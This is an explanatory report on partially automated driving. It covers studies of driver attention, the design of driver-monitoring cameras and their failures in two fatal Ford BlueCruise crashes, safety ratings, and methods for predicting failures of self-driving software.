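Drivers may not notice that automation makes them slower to recognize hazards. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes an experiment in which people drove about six kilometres in a simulator with and without automation. With automation, they recognized hazards more slowly but overestimated both their awareness of the situation and their readiness to respond.

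### What drivers do on real roads

Experiments show what can happen when a system fails. To find out how attentive drivers are the rest of the time, researchers film them with in-car cameras as they drive.

For *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) filmed ten people commuting in a Tesla Model S on a busy interstate for a week. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and another 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, glances lasted longer, and so did the longest periods of looking mostly away from the road. These long glances matter more than the average share of time spent watching the road, because a driver who watches it nearly all the time can still miss an error that starts during one long look at a phone.

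*Visual attention and steering wheel control* examines 16 Tesla owners driving on highways in free-flowing traffic. Immediately after they switched on Autopilot, they looked down and at the centre of the dashboard more often, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Vigilance declines gradually, so such a sudden change looks more like a decision to relax than a loss of vigilance.

Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, used similar observations to build a statistical model of how long each glance lasted and where the next one went. Their data came from 290 occasions when a driver switched Autopilot off in a non-critical situation. Engineers can use such a model to simulate a driver who looks away in a realistic pattern, instead of assuming one who always watches.

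In a longer study, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control and lane centring. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel, compared with manual driving. According to Hagerty's *study highlights the dangers of partially autonomous cars*, signs of inattention more than doubled over the month, and drivers became 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

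Ten drivers is a small sample, but the researchers repeated the study. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan and colleagues (2025) applied the same analysis to groups of ten, ten and nine people. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reports that all three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more with Pilot Assist than without it. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third did not, but its drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

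The increase over time is therefore less certain than the higher level of distraction. Volvo updated the software during the research, and the third group was made up of frequent highway drivers, so the groups differed in several ways. It is also unclear how much the automated steering matters. The 2021 study found no such increase with adaptive cruise control alone, but *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control* (2022) reports that ten other drivers became less attentive over four weeks with it.

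Drivers also learn what the car will tolerate. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, gave a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. At the time, Autopilot judged attention only by whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. In a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, these drivers triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time, and they spent more of the period around each warning looking away or doing something else. (One driver was responsible for 12 of the 16 occasions on which the car locked somebody out of the system.)

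### Evidence that drivers cope

The largest of these road studies, NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. In it, 120 drivers each borrowed one of ten cars for four weeks. They drove 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with both steering and speed control active. Drivers did engage in other tasks, but having the system on did not make them do so more, and their behaviour was consistent with active supervision. They also responded well to the car's requests to intervene.

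This is hard to reconcile with the Volvo studies. Four weeks was evidently long enough for some Volvo drivers to change their habits, so the length of the loan can't explain the difference. Averaging over the whole loan could hide a late increase in distraction, but Reagan's third group was distracted from the start. NHTSA's sample is much larger, which is a good reason not to generalize from the 29 Volvo drivers.

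*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2023), a study by a US road-safety charity, falls in between. It covers 30 people, each trained on one of five cars and tested on an easier and a harder section of highway. At first, drivers may have paid more attention with the system on than when driving manually. After six to eight weeks of practice, their attention had fallen significantly, at least on the easier road.

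This pattern suggests that drivers adjust their supervision to how demanding the road seems. Morando similarly found, in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, that where drivers looked depended closely on the lighting and on whether they were following another car, as well as on the automation. This adjustment makes sense for ordinary hazards, which are more common on difficult roads, but it protects less against software errors, which can happen on roads that look easy to a person.

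Most of these results come from highways, and drivers of city-street systems may behave differently. City traffic gives drivers more reasons to look up, but the software can also make more kinds of mistakes there. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews with users of Autopilot and Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta. One person described being caught out after "just not paying attention" when the car was new. Another would forget to nudge the wheel during a phone call until the car switched the system off. Interviews like these show that overreliance happens, but not how often.

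### Hands on the wheel or hands free

Two reports from 2023 reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether taking one's hands off the wheel makes matters worse.

The German car industry association commissioned *Level 2 hands-off* (2023) from fka, an engineering company in Aachen, which worked with two universities. The research combined a road test around Munich with four simulator studies and a survey of experienced users. With hands-free systems, drivers watched the road at least as much as with hands-on systems. They did not take longer to intervene when the system reached its limits, and the data suggested no increase in misuse. They were also no more confused about which tasks were theirs and which were the system's, provided that somebody had explained the system beforehand.

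In *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a review of published research for the UK's transport department, Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) concluded that hands-on assistance makes drivers less attentive than manual driving does, and that hands-free assistance reduces their attention further. They reasoned that having to steer keeps people attentive, while watching an uneventful road encourages them to look for stimulation elsewhere. They were unsure how far this applied to British drivers, who are generally less inclined than North Americans to do other things while driving.

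The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because fka's project compared hands-free systems that monitored the driver's gaze with hands-on systems that monitored the hands. The gaze monitoring may have offset any harm from hands-free driving. The association that paid for the work also represents companies that want to sell hands-free systems, although this doesn't make the results wrong.

The Volvo experiment separates the effect of holding the wheel from the effect of watching the road somewhat better, because everyone got reminders to look at the road and only some people had to hold the wheel. Holding it made no detectable difference, but the groups were small, and the true difference in crash rates could be around 20 percentage points in either direction. Pipkorn and colleagues add that hands on the wheel may well help against a sudden steering error, which a driver can resist by reflex.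 They also cite a 2017 track study in which drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road then had to hold the wheel, which helped them correct a lane drift when the car gave no alert.

On this evidence, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel is a reasonable precaution against swerves and drifts, but it protects poorly against a car that fails to brake. Hands-free driving seems acceptable only if the driver-monitoring camera reliably detects inattention, and Carsten and colleagues had doubts about the cameras available at the time.

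### Three reasons for a missed correction

Drivers may fail to correct the car because they aren't looking, are looking but don't expect a failure, or misunderstand what the system can do. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies.

The driver monitoring system is meant to bring drivers' eyes back to the road when they look away. Where drivers look before an emergency also matters. Although the Volvo drivers who crashed were watching the obstacle at the end, 70% of them had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. A monitor that tracks a driver's habits might therefore detect overreliance well before an error occurs.

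A camera is little help when a driver watches the road but expects the car to act, because the driver looks attentive. Such a driver needs a sign that the car won't respond. Pipkorn and colleagues think an early warning would help by making drivers start predicting for themselves, but the car can only give one if it detects the problem. The car could instead continuously show the driver what it has detected. *From awareness to intent* (2026) tested this with 48 people in a simulator that projected information onto the view ahead. Showing what the system perceived did most to improve drivers' awareness of the situation, which in turn improved their takeovers. With such a display, a driver could notice that the car hasn't detected a stopped vehicle.

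Designers could also make the car hold its lane less precisely, which Pipkorn and colleagues suggest would lead drivers to steer more and trust the system less. There is a limit to this, since Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a machine whose failures have been artificially increased. Victor and colleagues go further and conclude that the system should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakably clear that it needs an active driver who shares control.

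Misunderstanding concerns what the driver believes before setting off. Wiggerich cites the fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, in which a car on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing its path. Autopilot had no function for braking in that situation, and the NTSB concluded that the driver's pattern of use suggested he had misunderstood his role and relied on the system too much. A subtler mistake is to think that doing other things at the wheel is safer with the system on, as regular users did in a survey cited by Mueller and colleagues.

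Better information would help drivers, since a manual can leave out an important limit, as Ford's does with the 65 mph threshold. But information alone is not enough. Sixty of the Volvo drivers had classroom training that covered objects in the lane, and some of them still drove into one. What drivers learn about one version of a system may also be wrong for another. Wiggerich notes that BMW's 2016 system did not slow down for roundabouts and its 2019 system did, so somebody who moved from the newer car to the older one could easily expect it to slow down. If cars enforced their own limits, as Koopman proposes, drivers would not have to remember them, at least where the car can detect that it has reached one.

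## How does the car check that the driver is watching, and does it work?

A driver monitoring system can catch a driver who looks away from the road for several seconds at a time. Drivers who keep glancing back and forth are harder to catch, and no camera can show whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it. In both fatal BlueCruise crashes of early 2024, Ford's monitor classified the driver as attentive for the last five seconds before impact.

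### What the sensors measure

The simplest method is a torque sensor, which measures how hard the driver is twisting the steering wheel. A hand resting on the wheel pulls it slightly to one side, and the car warns the driver if it detects no such force for a while. In BlueCruise's hands-on mode, the first warning appears after 15 seconds without torque, according to the NTSB. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, calls this indirect monitoring because no sensor observes the driver. Torque is an unreliable sign of attention because a careful driver may hold the wheel too lightly to register, and drivers can prevent the warning without looking up, as the Tesla drivers in Mueller's study learned to do.

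Some cars have a touch-sensitive wheel instead. Electrodes in the rim detect the small electrical change a hand causes, so a light grip is enough and the driver doesn't have to nudge the wheel. But the sensor still measures only contact. On the Volvo test track, drivers who had to hold the wheel hit the obstacle about as often as those who didn't.

A camera comes closer to measuring attention. Carmakers usually mount it on the steering column or near the mirror and use infrared light so that it can film the driver's face at night without dazzling anyone. Software finds the face in each image, then estimates which way the head is pointing, and then the eyes. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) calls it an "owl" movement when drivers turn their head to look away, and a "lizard" movement when they move mainly their eyes. If the system loses track of the eyes, perhaps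 because the driver is wearing dark sunglasses, it can still detect owl movements but will miss lizard movements.

To earn points from Euro NCAP, the camera has to work in bright sun and near darkness, with all skin tones, and with drivers who wear a face mask or have a beard. It is allowed to fail when the driver wears a hat or very dark glasses, as long as the car warns the driver within ten seconds that the monitor isn't working.

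### From a glance to a warning

The 2022 Mach-E divides the driver's surroundings into zones, which include the windshield, the instrument panel, the central screen, the side windows and the footwells. It counts the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windshield zone. When they look away from it, the five-second timer for the first alert starts. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel when the time runs out, a message appears there, and a chime follows three seconds later if they keep looking down. If they are looking anywhere else, the message and the chime come together.

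If the driver still doesn't look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert the driver can feel. Finally, it brakes to about 6 mph, or to a standstill if it can't detect the lane lines. This has to be a last resort because a car stopped in a highway lane is the kind of hazard that both Fords hit. Some carmakers, including Tesla, also use a lockout, which denies the system to a driver who has ignored too many warnings.

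The weak point of Ford's design was the reset. The timer went back to zero whenever the software registered the driver's gaze on the windshield, even for a single observation of 0.2 seconds. (Ford told the NTSB that the car requires a longer look after an alert to a driver who was looking somewhere distant, such as the floor, but that this is unusual.)

Such a quick reset also makes the timer vulnerable to measurement errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software checks the driver's gaze five times a second and mistakes 1 in 100 off-road observations for a look at the windshield. A five-second look away involves 25 checks. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them resets the timer is:

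**1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%**

More than a fifth of five-second looks away from the road would then get no warning on time. If a reset required two full seconds of looking at the road, or ten checks in a row, chance errors would almost never prevent a timely warning. This calculation is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent. Glare on a driver's glasses, for example, lasts for more than one image.

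### Two alerts in San Antonio

The Ford driver in San Antonio, aged 44, had bought the car new, and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. On the evening of 24 February 2024 he was driving home to Houston, following directions on the central screen to a charging station. Police found no sign that he had been drinking. The Honda had stopped in the centre lane of a straight, lit highway, probably with some of its rear lights on. Its driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes impairment, but the NTSB could not determine why he had stopped there.

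| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 34 to 37 s | Ford driver begins a long look away from the road |
| 29 s | Message and chime |
| 13 to 16 s | Driver begins another long look away |
| 12 s | Honda comes into clear view, 1,300 feet ahead |
| 8 s | Message and chime; Honda about 880 feet ahead |
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Screen, 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road, 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Screen, 1.6 s |
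| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road, 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Screen, 1.0 s |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road, 0.2 s |

The start times of the two long looks are inferences from the timer, since each alert came after either five or eight seconds of looking away. The glances in the last five seconds come from the monitor's own memory, which stored the driver's gaze five times a second. (Elsewhere in its report the NTSB puts the road glances at no more than 0.4 seconds in total, which doesn't match its list.)

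The alert eight seconds before impact worked as Ford had designed it, and it came in time. The Honda had been in view for about four seconds, and a driver who looked up properly could have changed lanes, as the driver of a Chevrolet ahead had just done. But a very brief look at the road was enough to clear the alert.

Each of the last three looks at the road was long enough to reset the timer but too short for the driver to understand what was ahead. The NTSB cites laboratory research in which people spotted an obvious hazard in less than half a second of video when half of the clips contained one. When only 1 clip in 100 did, people who viewed the clips briefly missed 57% of the hazards. Stopped cars are rare on a quiet highway, so this driver had little reason to expect one.

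In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), also cited by the NTSB, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard. By that measure, only the look at the road that began 3.6 seconds before impact left the driver enough time for a useful response.

NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices recommend that no look away from the road last more than two seconds. The driver's last three looks at the screen were all within that limit, yet he spent four of his last five seconds looking at the screen. A monitor that checks each glance separately will miss this pattern.

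The driver told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all". He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. The NTSB concluded that he had enough time to see the Honda and act but failed to because he was distracted by the screen and relied too much on BlueCruise.

### The same driver under a stricter rule

Euro NCAP gives a car points for warning about a single look away from the road of three to four seconds. It gives more for detecting repeated short looks away, which it normally defines as a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds. The count ends only when the driver has looked at the road for long enough to take in the situation. Carmakers declare how long that is, and the testers use their figure, according to Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026).

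The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact. It adds the last four seconds to the five or eight seconds before each alert. The total actually covers the last 34 to 37 seconds, because the first long look away was nearly over when the last 30 seconds began. The driver would still have reached the 10-second limit by the second alert, unless he looked at the road long enough in between to reset the count. The published data don't show where he was looking for most of the time between the alerts. If he did reset the count, the next warning would have come in the last few seconds or not at all.

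So the 10-second rule might have warned him at about the same moment as the warning he ignored. The limit on single looks would have brought both of his alerts forward by at least a second, which is a modest gain. The main advantage is that the system would no longer have counted him as attentive again after a 0.4-second look at the road.

Euro NCAP also rewards cars that respond to distraction by making their collision warning or emergency braking more sensitive. The change has to begin within one second of the driver looking away and make the car react at least 0.2 seconds earlier. At 74.7 mph, a car travels about 22 feet in that time. The extra sensitivity lasts for a second or two after the driver's attention returns. This would not have helped in San Antonio, where the Ford's emergency braking never identified the Honda as a hazard. In principle it is still a good use of a gaze camera,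 because it helps even when the driver ignores the warning.

A good score is only limited evidence that driver monitoring works. Carmakers may let the driver silence distraction warnings for the rest of a trip by acknowledging the first one, if the car also adjusts its emergency systems. In the warning tests, the test driver looks away at prescribed places while driving without adaptive cruise control or lane centring, so the results reveal little about how people behave when the car is steering. Euro NCAP grades assisted driving separately and requires at least half marks for driver monitoring in that assessment.

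Stricter monitoring also has drawbacks. Drivers have to check their mirrors, and if the car warns them every time, they learn to ignore the warnings. For glances that are part of driving, Euro NCAP therefore awards points only for making the emergency systems more sensitive, not for warning the driver. Its testers also drive each car on public roads and note irrelevant warnings, and Euro NCAP may withhold points if drivers are likely to find a system unacceptable.

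### A phone in the line of sight

The Philadelphia crash, eight days after the one in San Antonio, exposed a different weakness. The NTSB concluded that alcohol had impaired the 23-year-old Ford driver and that cannabis may have made her impairment worse.

At 3:16 a.m., the Ford's driver had a clear view of the stopped cars around the curve for about five seconds at the speed she was going. She would have had nearly eight seconds at the work zone's 45 mph limit.

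Ford's monitor warned the driver 26 seconds before impact because she was looking away. Three seconds later it detected her eyes on the road. For the last five seconds before impact, it recorded her gaze on the windshield and classified her as attentive with high confidence, but a photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object in front of her, probably a phone.

NTSB investigators seated another person in the same model of car, matched his posture to the driver's, and had him look at a phone held in his line of sight to the road. The monitor consistently recorded that he was looking at the windshield. It could estimate the direction of his gaze, but its camera faced him and could not detect anything between him and the windshield. When he looked at points just below the windshield, the monitor classified his gaze correctly.

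The test shows that the driver could have used her phone without getting an alert, but it doesn't prove that she did. The NTSB never obtained the phone and says only that phone use was likely. Her impairment alone might have made her miss the stopped cars, and Ford did not design its monitor to detect impairment.

Euro NCAP now awards points for detecting phones in several places, including some in front of the windshield. The test leaves out part of the driver's forward view, so a car could pass and still miss phones in some of the places where Ford's system misses them.

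The NTSB asked Ford to make the monitors in its new vehicles detect short distractions that add up, tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at an object in front of it, and time alerts to keep glances away from the road as short as possible. Ford's answers to the investigators, as the NTSB reports them, mostly explain how the existing design works. Ford's owner's manual tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road and warns against hand-held devices. Ford can decline the recommendations, which don't cover cars already sold. The NTSB (2026) also called for federal performance standards, which would apply to every carmaker.

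### How other cars compare

Other carmakers' systems also had weak safeguards. The IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in Level 2 systems in March 2024, within days of the Philadelphia crash. It tested 14 systems and rated none of them good, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024).

| Rating | Systems |
|---|---|
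| Good | None |
| Acceptable | Lexus Teammate with Advanced Drive |
| Marginal | GM Super Cruise; Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-Link |
| Poor | The other 11, including Ford BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Beta) |

For a good rating, the IIHS requires a car to monitor the driver's gaze and hand position, and to give visual and audible warnings when the driver's attention leaves the road. The driver's hands must be on the wheel or ready to grab it, and the alerts must escalate and lead to an emergency procedure if the driver doesn't respond (IIHS test protocol). The rating covers more than monitoring, including whether the driver takes part in automatic lane changes, so a car can get a poor rating even if its camera works well.

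In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, the institute's president, David Harkey, points out that each category had at least one system that did well. Carmakers evidently knew how to build each safeguard, and he thought that some could fix their systems with a simple software update. The ratings cover software from early 2024 or before, including versions of both Tesla systems that predated a December 2023 recall.

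### Tesla's recall and its looser monitoring

That recall covered about two million cars, nearly all the Teslas in the United States with Autopilot. NHTSA had investigated a series of crashes and concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla sent the cars a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on automatic steering, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

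In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and NHTSA's preliminary tests had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

Comparing how often drivers missed the system's errors before and after the update would help show whether it worked. Crashes after the update don't by themselves show that it failed, because two million cars will have some crashes however good their warnings are. Making stricter monitoring opt-in is a clearer weakness, since the drivers who most need it are probably among the least likely to choose it.

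Tesla has since relaxed its monitoring in at least one respect. Version 15 of Full Self-Driving began reaching early users on 21 November 2026, and its release notes list "decreasing strictness in higher speed driver profiles" among the improvements, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). A driver profile sets how fast and assertively the car drives. Tesla also says in the notes that the camera can now monitor more drivers who wear hats and sunglasses, which is an improvement if it works.

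Tesla could defend the change by citing its claim, in the same notes, that the rate of critical interventions has improved 25-fold. If dangerous errors have fallen by that much, drivers could miss a share of them up to 25 times as large, such as 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 100, before crashes per mile increased. But this is Tesla's own figure for a version that few people have used, and Tesla doesn't say in the notes how much less strict the monitoring has become.

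The choice of profiles is also odd, because a faster car covers more ground during each second of inattention, which is a reason for stricter monitoring. Drivers also now have some control over how closely the car monitors them, since they pick the profile. Euro NCAP gives no monitoring points to a car whose driver can adjust the sensitivity by hand, although its rules don't bind Tesla in the United States.

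### What a gaze cannot show

Even a perfect gaze camera would measure only where the driver's eyes point. The NTSB distinguishes deliberate misuse, such as texting or watching videos, from unintentional lapses such as mind-wandering, which typically happens when the driver has too little to attend to. A camera has a good chance of catching texting because the driver usually looks away from the road. But a driver may look straight ahead while their mind wanders, or while waiting for the car to brake for an obstacle they have noticed, as the Volvo drivers did.

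Sleepiness is easier to detect because it shows in the eyelids. Euro NCAP treats closed eyes as a microsleep after one to two seconds and as sleep after three. The 2022 Mach-E's camera did not check for drowsiness. Ford had a separate feature for that, but it relied on variations in the driver's steering, so it worked only when the driver was steering. The car therefore did not detect drowsiness on long hands-free highway drives, when a driver is especially likely to fall asleep.

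Alcohol impairment is even harder to detect. Euro NCAP offers 2 of its 25 driver-monitoring points for detecting impairment from alcohol or drugs, and sets no detailed requirements for the warning.

People can also deceive monitors on purpose, whichever sensor the car uses. This is foreseeable misuse, so a safety case that relies on the monitor needs evidence from drivers who don't want to be monitored, as well as from cooperative test drivers.

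Steering can provide evidence of attention that gaze can't, because a driver who makes small, well-timed corrections through a bend must be following the road to some extent. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers are more inclined to take an active role with systems that stay on when they steer a little. But the car has to give drivers a reason to steer, and permission alone may not be enough. BlueCruise allowed steering within the lane, yet neither Ford driver touched the wheel hard enough to register in the five seconds before impact.

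## Can the car predict that its own software is about to fail?

A car can predict its own software's failures to some extent. In tests, monitoring software can flag most failures several seconds before they happen. But dangerous failures are rare, so even a monitor that is seldom wrong gives far more false alarms than true ones. On the road, NHTSA found crashes in which Tesla's system for detecting poor visibility gave an alert just before impact or never detected a problem.

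Failure prediction means estimating, while the car drives, whether its software is about to make a dangerous error. It could help where a gaze camera can't, when a driver watches an obstacle approach and waits for the car to brake. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a thesis from the Technical University of Munich, suggests that the car could also use the prediction to try to correct the error or switch to a safer backup before it hands control to a person.

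### Why being wrong 1% of the time is too often

Engineers judge a monitor by its recall, the share of real failures it catches, and by its false-positive rate, the share of harmless moments when it gives an alarm. A driver cares more about precision, the share of alarms that are right. Lead time, the time between a warning and the moment the crash becomes unavoidable, also matters.

As an invented example, suppose a car's software makes one dangerous error per 100 hours of driving. A monitor predicts every 10 seconds whether the software is about to fail, which adds up to 36,000 predictions in that time. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 1%.

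| In 100 hours | Failure coming | No failure coming |
|---|---|---|
| 10-second windows | 1 | 35,999 |
| Alarms | 0.9 | about 360 |

The driver hears a false alarm about every 17 minutes. The general relation is:

**precision = (recall × failures) ÷ (recall × failures + false-positive rate × harmless windows)**

The share of alarms that are correct is 0.9 ÷ 360.9, or 0.25%, which is about one in 400. A driver who learns from experience will conclude that the alarm means nothing.

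If drivers would tolerate one false alarm in ten hours, the false-positive rate has to fall to 10 in 36,000, or about 0.03%, which requires a monitor 36 times as selective as the one in the example. Even then, only one alarm in twelve would be right. That may be acceptable, since people tolerate smoke detectors that are mostly set off by cooking.

Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are right, hides this problem. A monitor that never gave an alarm would be right in 35,999 of the 36,000 windows, an accuracy of 99.997%. Precision measured in a laboratory can also mislead. If half of the test recordings end in failure, the example monitor's precision is about 99%, because the test contains so few harmless moments.

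How much a false alarm matters depends on how the car responds to it. A chime every 17 minutes is intolerable, but a driver might not notice if the car left a slightly longer gap to the vehicle in front. A weak monitor may therefore be good enough for making the car drive more cautiously but useless for alerting the driver.

### Four ways to build a monitor

Most monitors use one of four methods, or a mixture of them.

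| Method | Input | What it learns from | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar scenes | Camera images | Images of normal driving | How unusual the current image is |
| Estimating uncertainty | The driving network's own input | The driving network's training data | How much repeated predictions vary |
| Learning from past failures | Images, the car's motion, its planned path | Recordings that ended in a failure, and recordings that didn't | The probability of a failure soon |
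| Cross-checking | The software's decision and a second opinion | Varies; a fixed rule needs no training | The size of the disagreement |

### Unfamiliar scenes

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. If it is trained only on images of dry roads in daylight, it learns to rebuild those well but produces a poor copy of a snowy road. The monitor uses the difference between the copy and the original, called the reconstruction error, as a measure of how unfamiliar the scene is, and gives an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold.

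Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) presented a monitor of this kind, SelfOracle, in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested it on driving networks in Udacity's simulator, under conditions the networks had not encountered in training. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the collisions and departures from the road, up to six seconds in advance. They could set its alarm threshold using only data from normal driving, by deciding how many false alarms to accept in that data.

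This method doesn't need examples of failures, so it is attractive for detecting problems that nobody has thought of. But an unfamiliar scene isn't necessarily dangerous. A lorry painted with a giant face would produce a large reconstruction error even if the driving software handled it without difficulty. More seriously, the software can fail in a scene that looks completely ordinary and produces only a small error.

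### Measuring the software's doubt

The next method estimates how uncertain the driving network is. A simple way to do this is to train an ensemble, which is several copies of the network trained from different random starting points, and compare their outputs. If five copies output steering angles of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, they agree, and the average is probably reliable. If they output −3, 0, 1, 4 and 6 degrees, the average of 1.6 is not much different, but the copies disagree too much for it to be reliable.

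Dropout does something similar with a single network. The software runs the same image through the network several times, switching off a different random set of the network's internal units each time, and measures how much the answers vary. This avoids training and storing several networks, but the car still has to repeat the calculations.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) compared both techniques in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, again in the Udacity simulator. Both gave warnings several seconds ahead and outperformed a monitor based on autoencoders. Ensembles detected most failures without false alarms.

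That is a much better result than SelfOracle's, but how convincing it is depends on the length of the test. By the rule of three, it takes about 10,800 harmless windows without an alarm, or 30 hours of driving, to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.03%. The windows would also have to be independent and resemble owners' real driving. Windows from a few simulated tracks repeated many times meet neither condition.

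Ensembles have a more basic weakness: their members usually learn from the same data. If that data includes no overturned lorries, all five members may classify a road blocked by one as clear. Molloy and McDermid warned about this overconfidence.

Researchers are now asking the same question about vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests how corrupted camera images affect these models' accuracy and calibration. When a well-calibrated model reports 90% confidence, for example, it is right nine times out of ten. The paper tests only models with at most 10 billion parameters, because the model has to run quickly on the car's own hardware. Any confidence threshold depends on good calibration, which matters most when the image is bad.

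### Learning from past failures

A monitor can also learn directly from earlier mistakes. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a camera-based driving model on recordings of human drivers. They then measured how far the model's decisions differed from the humans' and trained another model to predict the size of that difference from the scene. They reasoned that heavy traffic, complicated junctions and bad weather make failures more likely.

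This method makes training examples easy to collect, since no driver has to intervene. But it counts any large disagreement between human and machine as a failure, even a harmless one about when to brake for a red light.

Kuhn and colleagues used disengagements instead, starting with a 2020 paper. Kuhn, who worked at both the university and BMW while writing the thesis, treats a disengagement as a sign that the whole system could not handle the situation, whichever component was at fault. The monitor learns to distinguish sequences that led to a disengagement from those that did not, and it needs no information about how the driving software works.

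Kuhn trained three classifiers to estimate the probability of failure. The first used the car's speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and rate of turning. The second used the car's series of planned paths, and the third used camera images processed to highlight changes between them. A combined monitor merged the three probabilities.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The car's motion | 78.8% |
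| Planned paths | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three combined | 89.1% |

Seven seconds before the disengagement, the combined monitor still predicted over 86% of failures, with a false-positive rate of less than 15%. The lead time is generous, since a car at 70 mph covers about 720 feet in seven seconds. The problem is false alarms. If the rate were 15% for every 10-second window of ordinary driving, the driver would get 54 of them an hour. Disengagements are more common than dangerous errors, which slightly raises the share of alarms that are correct, but with one disengagement an hour (an invented figure), that share would still be about 1 in 64.

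This calculation is a bit unfair to Kuhn, since a practical system would merge alarms that occur close together, and a higher threshold would reduce false alarms, though it would also miss more failures. But 15% is about 500 times 0.03%, and these adjustments seem unlikely to close that gap without losing most of the recall.

The timing of the training examples also matters. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) presents 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Drivers often began to brake or steer while the system was still on. A monitor trained on the last second or two before a disengagement could therefore learn to detect the driver's reaction and appear to predict failures that the driver had already noticed. It would then score well in tests but be of no use to a driver who hadn't reacted. Predictions made seven seconds ahead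 are much less likely to have this problem.

### A second opinion

Cross-checking compares the driving software's decision with the output of another source, which may be a separately trained network, a different kind of sensor or a simple rule. A large disagreement means at least one of them is wrong.

Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2019) tried this on Tesla's Autopilot in *Arguing Machines*. They trained their own network to steer and compared its decisions with Autopilot's on recordings from real roads. Disagreement between the two predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that human reviewers had judged to be challenging situations needing supervision. The experiment required no access to Autopilot's internals. But the invented monitor also had a recall of 90%, and whether a driver could tolerate such a system depends on how often the two networks disagree over something unimportant.

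Rules for predicting failure can be very simple. The study of 16,446 takeovers modeled how people brake with a formula based on how fast the vehicle ahead appears to grow, the car's speed and the gap. Disengagements were more likely when the vehicle ahead appeared to grow faster than the formula predicted for a human-driven car. A monitor could run such a formula alongside the driving software and react when the car approaches another vehicle in a way that a human driver would not. But the formula would need a reliable measurement of the vehicle ahead, and *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* lists discrepancies in the recorded data about that vehicle among the recurring circumstances of takeovers.

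How much a monitor helps depends on how independent its errors are of the driving software's errors. Suppose each misses 1 stopped vehicle in 100 (these figures are invented too). If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same vehicle about once in 10,000 cases. But if half of each one's misses happen because glare washes out the image from a camera they share, both miss it about once in 200 cases, or 50 times as often. Improving the monitor's software would barely help, because most of these joint misses come from the shared camera.

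A different sensor provides more independence, but the car then has to decide which sensor to rely on. Kuhn trained a separate monitor for each sensor and gave more weight to the sensor that was less likely to be failing, which improved an object-detection network by 4.6%. Here the prediction changes what the car does without involving the driver.

### Monitors for end-to-end driving

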